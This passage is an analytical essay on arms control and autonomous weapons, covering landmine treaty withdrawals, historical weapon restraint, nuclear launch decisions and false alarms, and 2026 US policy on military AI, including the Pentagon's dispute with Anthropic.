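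Mines do much the same thing now as they did in 1997, so their design cannot explain the change. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study of Finland by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), gives most weight to new assessments of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine, but also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes the Russian defences of 2023, which stretched more than 800 kilometres and included dense minefields. These defences played a significant part in stopping Ukraine's counteroffensive that year.

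The treaty's wording also gave nervous governments a reason to leave early. It bars members at war from withdrawing until the war ends, so that the ban holds in wartime. When Ukraine tried to "suspend" its membership in July 2025, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Delval and Rogers argue that the other five left while they could still do so lawfully.

The pattern fits Dafoe's prediction that states will drop their restraint when they lose their shelter. Five of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia left the treaty, and no other party to it did. Norway, the sixth, stayed, so a dangerous neighbour alone does not determine whether a state leaves. The objections to mines have not weakened. Global Rift reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and that at least 84 per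 cent of them were civilians.

### What separates the limits that held

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who wrote the CNAS study and the later article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), distinguish between states wanting a limit and being able to make it work. How much states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its horror or its power to disrupt. Horror here includes cruel injuries and harm to civilians. Disruption includes making a crisis more dangerous and upsetting the social order, as crossbows did by letting commoners kill knights.

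Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can comply with it in practice, how many states must agree, and whether each can see what the others do. Whether it is legally binding matters little. States have broken binding treaties and kept to informal understandings, because in wartime they fear retaliation more than disapproval.

The table applies these factors to limits that held, limits that failed and two kinds of autonomous weapon. The ratings are rough judgments, and anyone who rates the historical cases already knows how they ended.

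| Limit | Military value, as judged at the time | Horror or disruption | A clear line that forces can obey | States needed | Can others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Moderate, with substitutes | High | Yes | Many | Partly, from injuries | Has held since 1995 |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Moderate | High | Yes | Few | Yes | Held on the battlefield |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | High | Clear, but hard to obey | Few | Mostly | Failed in both wars |
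| Bombing cities | High | High | No | Few | Yes | Failed within a year |
| Biological weapons after 1972 | Disputed | High | Yes | Few at first | No | Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
| Anti-personnel mines | Low at first, now high near Russia | High | Yes | Many | Partly | Five members left |
| Autonomous defence against missiles | Very high | Low | Fairly clear | Many | Hardly | No ban |
| Autonomous weapons that attack people | Uncertain, probably rising | High, but disputed | Depends on the definition | Many | Hardly | Under discussion at the UN |

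Military value only partly explains which limits held. Gas and the bombing of cities are the best pair to compare, since the same governments faced both choices in the same war. British and German commanders bombed cities, but this did not break civilian morale as advocates of bombing had promised. They did not drop gas on those cities, although it could have caused terrible suffering.

Part of the difference is how clear each rule was. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" needs no negotiation, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule against bombing civilians raised similar questions because factories and railways stood among houses. Leaders also expected different results from the two weapons. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did 20 times as much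 damage to morale as to buildings. Nobody with his influence made such a case for gas in 1940.

Being able to check compliance did not protect the cities. Everybody could see them burning, so each side knew that the other had crossed the line, and this sped up the retaliation. The Soviet programme shows the opposite danger, which is that a side can cheat without fear of a response when nobody can see the breach.

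CNAS concludes that complete bans usually do better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and suggests that a total ban on submarines might have lasted. That is possible, but the Soviet Union broke one complete ban, and five states have left another. The table also has only six historical cases, so several explanations will fit them equally well. Even if each of the first five factors had only two possible values, they could combine in 32 ways.

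### Applying the factors to autonomous weapons

A ban on all military AI would be unclear about what it covered. CNAS compares it to a promise by late nineteenth-century armies to do without industry, which would have left them arguing over whether a civilian railway could carry troops. A ban on a particular use is more realistic. Navies would be very reluctant to give up automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, and few people find those guns horrifying. Weapons that choose people as targets draw much stronger objections and have so far proved less useful.

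*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable on most of them. It argues that the same models and chips serve civilian and military purposes and that AI has no close substitute, so a state that holds back risks falling behind.

The point about civilian technology is weaker than it looks, because submarines and bombers used engines much like those in civilian machines, yet governments could easily define a submarine. Those limits failed because of how the weapons worked in war. AI also has substitutes for some tasks, such as the cable-guided drones used in Ukraine, but not for last-second missile defence.

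Verification is the harder problem, because an autonomous weapon may differ from a human-controlled one only in its software, which a government could change soon after inspectors leave. CNAS suggests limits on things that outsiders can observe, such as a ban on all small armed drones, whatever their software, or rules for how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels. The drone ban made more sense in 2022 than it does now, because both armies in Ukraine have since come to depend on small drones.

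Examining wreckage might be a more modest check. Investigators could tell that Russia's Molniya drones had no antennas for an operator's link, so if a rule required every attack drone to carry a working link, they could identify some violations afterwards. The rule would catch only the most obvious cases, because the presence of an antenna does not prove that anybody used it.

On these factors, autonomous weapons that attack people resemble anti-personnel mines more than blinding lasers. Like mines, they appeal most to states that fear invasion and are short of soldiers. A treaty might therefore attract many safe countries and change how some countries that don't join behave, yet lose the members with the most reason to want the weapons.

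### Were the abandoned weapons ever attractive?

Sceptics argue that governments gave up only weapons they did not much want. CNAS partly agrees, noting that many successful limits concern weapons that are not particularly effective. If the sceptics are right, past cases of restraint are weak evidence that governments would limit an effective weapon.

Researchers can test whether a weapon was attractive by looking at what decision-makers believed before the decision to limit it. Useful evidence includes what commanders requested, how much governments spent, what tests had found and what officials thought their rivals had. The best sign is that the people who would have to fight without the weapon asked to keep it. Later explanations deserve less weight, because an official who lost the argument may say that the weapon never mattered, while a president who cancelled it may exaggerate the sacrifice.

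By this standard, the sceptics are right about Project Pluto, since no military service had asked for the missile. They are wrong about blinding lasers, which the US Army was developing for its soldiers until shortly before the ban. American biological weapons are a mixed case, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind but the official review doubted its value.

How much Sweden seems to have given up by forgoing a nuclear bomb depends on the date. Its commanders wanted the bomb in 1954 but had lost much of their enthusiasm by 1965. That change would support the sceptics' view that Sweden gave up little if officers had learned that the bomb would not work as they hoped. But many feared for their budgets, so the weapon may have been as useful as ever.

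Matthijs Maas warns in Verfassungsblog that giving up a weapon does not prove that nobody wanted it. He accepts that some projects were unworkable or redundant, but finds that governments dropped others because of infighting, treaty commitments or public pressure.

The collapse of a limit on a weapon does not prove that the weapon was valuable. British and German leaders abandoned their restraint on bombing cities partly because of a navigation error and partly because of a theory about morale that turned out to be wrong. Whether limits held or failed, leaders acted on what they expected a weapon to do, and they were often mistaken.

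### Restraint that leaves no trace

Maas thinks that historians undercount restraint. People remember weapons that armies used and treaties that collapsed, but mostly forget weapons that nobody built. In one of his examples, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material for contaminating ground. Another is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

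In *No True Scotland*, Maas illustrates this problem with what Benjamin Breen calls the "wooden stupa effect". In the second century, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning eventually burned them down, and because wood leaves so little behind, people now remember Rome's stone buildings instead.

Maas is probably right about the direction of this bias, but secret cheating also leaves few traces, which biases the count the other way. A list of cases of restraint drawn up in 1975 would have included the Soviet Union's promise to give up biological weapons, which it was secretly breaking. Many unbuilt weapons were also never serious proposals. Teller's bomb would have been far too large for almost any target, so the United States gave up little by not building it. Including every abandoned design would add cases without showing how often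 governments give up something they want.

### Why a list gives no base rate

To work out how often states hold back, researchers need to know how many attractive weapons states considered, including those they adopted. A list of abandoned weapons, however long, doesn't include that total.

Suppose that states hold back from a share *s* of all attractive weapons. Let *a* be the chance that a case of restraint enters the historical record, and *b* the chance that a case of adoption does. The share of restraint in the record will be

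*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If states hold back 30 per cent of the time, but the record includes only 20 per cent of those cases and 90 per cent of adoptions, restraint will make up about 9 per cent of the record. A historian who took that figure at face value would think restraint less than a third as common as it was. The share would be 100 per cent in a collection of only restraint cases and zero in a collection of only broken treaties, however often states held back. Neither collection can be used to work out the true rate without some estimate of what is missing.

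A fairer method would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Bleek's count of countries that explored nuclear weapons comes close, but it covers only one weapon. The Hague conference of 1899 provides a very small list. Its delegates restricted three new weapons: explosives dropped from balloons, shells filled with poison gas, and bullets that expand in the body. The limit on air attack failed. The limit on gas failed in the First World War, but a later ban mostly held in Europe during the Second. Many states still keep expanding bullets out of war, although police forces use them. The record is mixed, and three weapons are too few to estimate a success rate. The delegates also chose weapons that they thought they could limit, which may make restraint look easier than it usually is.

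Failed attempts to limit weapons by agreement should be counted separately from cases where a government drops a weapon by itself, as the United States did with Pluto. CNAS lists 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, and many of those meetings produced nothing lasting. Their record is evidence of how often diplomacy works, but little evidence of how often governments give up weapons on their own.

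Any count of successes and failures also goes out of date. In 2022, CNAS listed the landmine ban as largely successful, three years before five members gave notice that they would leave. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. Because a limit that still holds may fail later, researchers should record how long each limit has lasted instead of classing it as a success or failure. Ten or twenty years of restraint can be worth having, especially if they cover a dangerous period.

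### Which claims the record can refute

Autonomous weapons already exist, and history supports the claim that someone will use them. Iraq used poison gas in the 1980s and the Syrian government used it in the 2010s, despite one of the strongest taboos in war.

Blinding lasers are a good counterexample to the supposed law that no great power passes up a useful weapon. The prediction that all major powers will widely use autonomous weapons often rests on that law. The prediction could still be true, because autonomy may be far more useful than a laser that blinds people, but its supporters have to show this for particular military tasks and cannot simply appeal to history. Those who say only that great powers *usually* adopt useful weapons need a base rate, which nobody has.

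The record better supports the conditional version of the claim, in which states adopt a weapon as long as their incentives favour it. The landmine withdrawals are good evidence for this version, because the most exposed treaty members changed their policies after the threat from Russia grew. The same evidence implies that lowering a threat could make restraint easier.

The strongest claim was that autonomy will spread to every military decision and that nobody will be able to reverse it. The US Navy withdrew its autonomous anti-ship missile, and dozens of countries destroyed their mines, so armed forces can give up weapons that strike without human approval. But the Navy had also lost its main target, and Finland's plans show that a state can also reverse its restraint. The decision to launch nuclear weapons comes closest to an ideal test of whether autonomy will reach every decision. The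 ideal test would be a decision that leaders have very little time to make, where a rival's speed could be disastrous and people have nevertheless kept control for decades.

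## Nuclear launch under extreme time pressure

There is no public evidence that the United States or the Soviet Union ever let a machine make the whole decision to launch nuclear weapons. If the need for speed alone were enough to remove people from military decisions, this should have been one of the first to be automated.

### From detection to decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites detect the heat of its engines within about a minute. Bruce Blair, a leading scholar of nuclear command and former launch officer, reported that warning crews then had three minutes to judge whether the data showed a real attack. He also estimated that American missiles would launch from silos about five minutes after a president's decision and from submarines about fifteen minutes after.

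| Step | Missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Detection by satellite | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| First assessment | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| From decision to launch from silos | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for everything else | 21 minutes | 1 minute |

"Everything else" includes reaching the president, connecting advisers, explaining the options and choosing one. The United States also wants two kinds of sensor to confirm a warning before trusting it, and its northern radars detect missiles from Russia only about 15 minutes before they land. A president who waits for the radars therefore has about ten minutes to be briefed and decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast left him six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

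Soviet leaders had similar worries. In late 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared that these could reach Moscow in under ten minutes. American officials replied that the missile's range was too short.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an enemy attack but before the enemy's missiles land. Both superpowers built forces that could do this. American officials usually call their version "launch under attack" and stress that a president does not have to use it.

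A country that launches its nuclear missiles before incoming warheads land can retaliate with weapons that the warheads would have destroyed, mainly missiles in silos. The country hopes that an enemy who expects this will not attack. Launching sooner stops none of the incoming warheads, whereas firing sooner in ship defence can save the ship.

Suppose that a warning is real with probability *p*. Let *S* be the value of the weapons saved by launching at once if it is real, and *W* the harm from launching if it is false. Launching on the warning makes sense only if

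*pS* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*S* + *W*).

If *W* is 100 and *S* is 20, a leader should be at least 83 per cent sure of an attack before launching. If most of the country's weapons would survive anyway, *S* might be only 1, and the leader should be 99 per cent sure. A government can therefore reduce the pressure to launch quickly by protecting its weapons, without speeding up its decisions.

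### Advance delegation and Perimeter

An attack might also kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. Leaders can prepare for this by giving that authority to other people, rather than to a machine, beforehand. By the end of 1959, President Eisenhower had authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him in time. British prime ministers write a letter for the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine to open if the government has been destroyed.

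The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, which it put into service in 1985. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreements about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, he writes, Perimeter would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and then wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. The journalist David Hoffman describes the system more fully in *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Soviet officers.

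| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Switching the system on in a crisis | Senior leaders |
| Looking for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil with seismic, light and radiation sensors | Automatic |
| Checking whether the General Staff could still communicate | Automatic |
| Passing launch authority to officers in a deep bunker | Automatic, under conditions set beforehand |
| Deciding whether to fire the command rockets | The bunker officers, in Hoffman's account |
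| Broadcasting launch orders from the rockets in flight | Automatic |
| Launching the nuclear missiles | Automatic once they received the order, in Hoffman's account; by commanders, in Horowitz's |

Soviet designers also considered a version with no officers in the bunker. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles, told American interviewers in 1993 that the military leadership rejected it. If he was right, the Soviet Union could have built a fully automatic system but chose to keep a person in it.

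The American launch-order system was also partly automated. A person had to activate it, but it then sent the order to commanders in the field automatically. From 1967 to 1991, the United States also kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders in flight. It is not known to have had anything like Perimeter's automatic transfer of authority.

Perimeter was meant partly to slow decisions down. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that a leader with a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter American leaders who did not know it existed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

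### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live computers. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a missile.

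On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile force showed two incoming missiles and then 200. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero. Bomber crews started their engines before officers realised that different command posts were seeing different numbers. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, described one such alarm in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to call Carter when he learned in another call that the other sensors showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

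The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and did not trust the new system.

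Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is more doubtful, because Petrov had no launch authority and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from ground radars. If Podvig is right, the other people and sensors in the chain mattered more than Petrov's courage.

A machine that launched whenever its main display showed an attack would have started a war in each of the three years. A better machine would have compared several sensors, as the American officers did. Petrov's reasoning that an attack with only five missiles made no sense would have been harder to program, because nobody had foreseen that alarm.

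As with Patriot in 2003, the rarity of real attacks makes even a small error rate dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives one serious false alarm a year and that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. An alarm then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If an independent radar confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, a confirmed alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, which is still far too low to justify launching. A real attack would be much more likely during a crisis, but that is also when officers are most likely to believe a false alarm.

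Machine learning does not remove the problem. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm largely on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. Nobody could know how well the simulations matched a real attack until one came. An enemy or a third party might also deceive or hack the algorithm.

### Forces that can wait

Both superpowers found ways to reduce the need for fast decisions. The most important was to put missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not reliably find. By 1967 the United States had 41 of these submarines, carrying 656 missiles. Their commanders could retaliate hours or days after an attack, so the fifteen minutes they needed to launch hardly mattered.

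A few submarines can provide a lot of protection. If eight are at sea and an enemy has an even chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that the outcome of each hunt is independent. If the enemy discovered a way to track every submarine at once, it might destroy all eight as easily as one.

The United States and the Soviet Union both put land-based missiles in hardened silos, and the Soviet Union also put some on trucks and trains. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always had a command aircraft in flight, carrying a general who could order retaliation if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. But improvements in missile guidance made silos less safe, which helped create the time pressure that made launch on warning attractive.

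A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can keep its missiles much less ready to launch, as Britain does. Britain has kept at least one submarine on patrol since 1969, and since the 1990s it has said that the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. It faced the same Soviet and then Russian forces as the United States, though it also had American protection.

Secure forces make *g* and *b* small in the delegation game, while *c* includes an accidental nuclear war. A government can then keep human approval without having to trust its rival or inspect the rival's software.

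This does not explain everything the superpowers did. The United States had the most secure submarines but kept the ability to launch its silo missiles on warning long after the Cold War ended. Supporters argue that this ability makes an enemy less confident that a first strike would succeed. A believer in social shaping would add that the Air Force had a strong interest in keeping its silo missiles useful.

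### How much the machines took over

A determinist can read this history as one of steady automation. In the early 1950s, when an attack would have come by bomber, leaders could expect hours of warning. By the early 1980s they had minutes, and Perimeter could detect an attack, check for contact with the leadership, transfer launch authority and send the orders. The only human step left in wartime was a decision by a few officers in a sealed bunker, with instruments showing nuclear explosions overhead and nobody to consult. They might have treated that decision as a formality, as an overworked reviewer may treat a long list of targets. Eisenhower's instructions also show that a democratic government gave up some of the president's control when it feared responding too slowly.

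This reply is right that time pressure changed who could decide and how much they could consider, but it is weaker evidence that machines were bound to make the final decision to launch. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect explosions that had already happened, which are much harder to misidentify than a distant launch. Advance delegation kept the decision with people. Governments also sometimes chose to make launching slower. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks so that nobody could use them without a code.

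People who cared about speed resisted even the locks. Blair said that during his service in the 1970s the Air Force had set the codes for its silo missiles to eight zeros, so that the codes could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

China's record also supports both sides. For decades it reportedly stored most of its small force's warheads separately from the missiles, and planned to retaliate only after an attack. More recently, according to the Pentagon, China has been building early-warning satellites and moving towards the ability to launch on warning. Competition may therefore be making China less restrained, although a person can still make the decision to launch on warning.

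The determinist's best reply is that nobody had a machine worth trusting in 1983. It was easy to refuse to let a crude system start a nuclear war, but a much better one may be harder to refuse. People kept the launch decision for themselves through decades of intense rivalry, but we don't know what they would have done with today's AI.

### AI and confidence in retaliation

Horowitz's central prediction is that the more a nuclear-armed state trusts its ability to retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first strike has more reason to accept an unreliable machine. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to do so than the United States.

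He also sees the pattern in new weapons. In 2016, when the U.S. Air Force was planning the B-21 bomber as a crewed aircraft, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said that he liked "the man in the loop". Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a nuclear warhead. It announced a test in October 2025. This comparison only partly supports his argument, because an uncrewed weapon can still need a human order to attack.

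Horowitz also expects the type of government to matter. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and might like a system in which fewer people can refuse an order to launch. Robert Work made a similar prediction about authoritarian armies. Yet the Soviet Union, an authoritarian state that feared a surprise attack, apparently rejected the fully automatic version of Perimeter. Leaders who distrust their officers may also distrust a machine, since it might start a war they did not order.

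AI could do the most harm by making retaliation less certain. Drones could watch for the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow seas, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could listen for submarines. Software could combine this information almost instantly. A government that feared losing its hidden weapons might prepare to launch sooner, or even strike first in a crisis.

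Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well enough soon. An attacker would have to track all the mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Better AI helps recognise faint signals, but it does much less to improve batteries or undersea communication.

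Faster conventional war could also put pressure on nuclear command, even if the nuclear forces themselves use no AI. A government that feared losing a conventional war within hours might adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. The danger is greater if conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communication links, because an attack on those systems would impair both.

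But AI could also give leaders more time. If software detected a launch sooner, or identified a false alarm within seconds, the president would have longer to think. Whether this helps depends on how much officers trust the software. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. Officers who trusted the software too much might accept a false warning that Petrov would have questioned, while those who trusted it too little might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm.

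He acknowledges the lack of evidence for these claims, since states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. His prediction about confidence in retaliation fits the Cold War reasonably well, but the main test will be whether states with vulnerable forces automate more than states with secure ones.

### Pledges and a proposed ban

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American pledge covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end their use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that July, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz's list of states that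 have made such a commitment does not include Russia.

None of these statements is a treaty, and none provides for inspections. They also do not rule out AI in early warning. The word "informing" in the American pledge suggests that a person must help assess a warning as well as give the order, but the pledge does not specify how much that person must be able to check. The Biden–Xi understanding mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

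In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A law would be harder to abandon than a pledge, because a president could not repeal it alone.

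The ban was not law in early December 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's. The two chambers have to agree on a single text. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warned in July that the final rules on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from the drafts.

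The committee's text would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on that in a separate bill, but the Arms Control Association reports that the committee left it out. A ban on AI launch decisions would also leave the time pressure in place. A president could still have ten minutes to decide whether to believe software that reports an attack and recommends a response.

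## What governments are choosing in 2026

In 2026, President Trump ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI faster, a Senate committee proposed legal limits on autonomous weapons, and diplomats in Geneva argued about a treaty. The American decisions are the easiest to examine because the US government publishes far more about its plans than the Chinese or Russian government does.

### The order of 5 June

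Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, replacing an earlier memorandum on AI and national security. The White House justified it partly by what rivals were doing, complaining that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Robert Work had worried about such rivals a decade earlier. In the delegation game, the White House was claiming that *q*, the chance that a rival delegates, is high. The order names no country or weapon, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

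The order tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Giving a crew member an abort button would meet that standard, and having a commander ground a faulty drone after its first flight might too. The order does not require a person to approve each attack.

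Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year afterwards. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the only published standard. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. A yearly review could help the policy keep up with the technology, but it also gives each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the policy.

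Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the hurry in a June letter, asking how the new Directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops. He also pointed out that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The Patriot shootings of 2003 make his first concern credible. His second extends the usual account of risk, because an enemy who can trigger a machine's mistakes will time them to do the most damage.

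### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", which suggests some of the control over equipment and training that normally belongs to the Army, Navy or Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

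The team's leaders set their first deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, and give Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, but if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

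The plan calls for less autonomy than the command's name suggests. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Hegseth also concluded from Ukraine that the ability to adapt mattered more than any one type of drone. An armed force could do all of this with remote pilots who approve every attack.

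The command could still make autonomy more likely later. If it buys huge numbers of drones, it will run short of pilots, as Ukraine has. It will also have a budget, career paths for robotics specialists and a general who needs to show results. MacKenzie's history of missile guidance suggests that such an organisation will find reasons to want more of what it was set up to provide.

### The Senate committee's rules

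The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump's order. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted rules on autonomous weapons that largely followed a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but wanted commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the draft would essentially ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

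That phrase comes from the Directive, and the committee tried to make it more specific by listing features that each system must have. These requirements would probably affect some weapons very differently from others, for example a ship's automatic gun and a drone that has lost its radio link.

| Required feature | Automatic gun on a crewed ship | Drone that has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by an operator | The crew can watch it | Impossible until the link returns |
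| A way to intervene or stop the attack | The crew can switch it off, perhaps too late | Only limits set before launch, such as a timer |
| Manual control as a fail-safe | Available | Unavailable |
| Monitoring data for the operator | Continuous | None during the attack |
| Records of target data and the system's reasoning | Stored on the ship | Destroyed with the drone unless it sent them earlier |

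If officials read the list strictly, it would rule out drones that select targets without a communications link, which are the drones that jamming makes most attractive. If they decided that a time limit and a boundary on the map count as ways to stop an attack, the rules would change much less. This choice matters more than whether the law includes the word "judgment".

The committee would also write the Directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The database would make the risk of accidents easier to estimate. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

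The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The extension would cover software that proposes long lists of targets for people to approve, which the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out.

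In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both bills as attempts by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes over the war in Iran and the dismissal of senior officers. The limits on AI may therefore reflect distrust of the current leadership as well as worries about the technology.

The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debating it failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers later produced a compromise text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Negotiators can keep, weaken or drop a committee's proposals, and both chambers still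 had to vote on the result. The June rules are therefore evidence of what senators from both parties were willing to require, but they do not yet bind anybody.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic let the military use its model Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that attack without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from ruling out any legal use.

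Negotiations failed, and on 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the two limits. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to power them, and he offered to help with research to make it more reliable. The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement.

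Both sides therefore said they did not currently want the weapons they were arguing about. They disagreed about who should decide. Anthropic wanted a promise in its contract, while the Pentagon thought the law and its own policy should be the only limits. This difference matters because neither US law nor the Directive requires a human in the loop, and officials can rewrite the Directive whenever they choose.

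On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. US forces reportedly still used Claude to help organise attacks when the war in Iran began the next day. In March Hegseth designated the company a national security risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. Reuters calls the move unprecedented in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued, and has estimated its losses in the billions of dollars.

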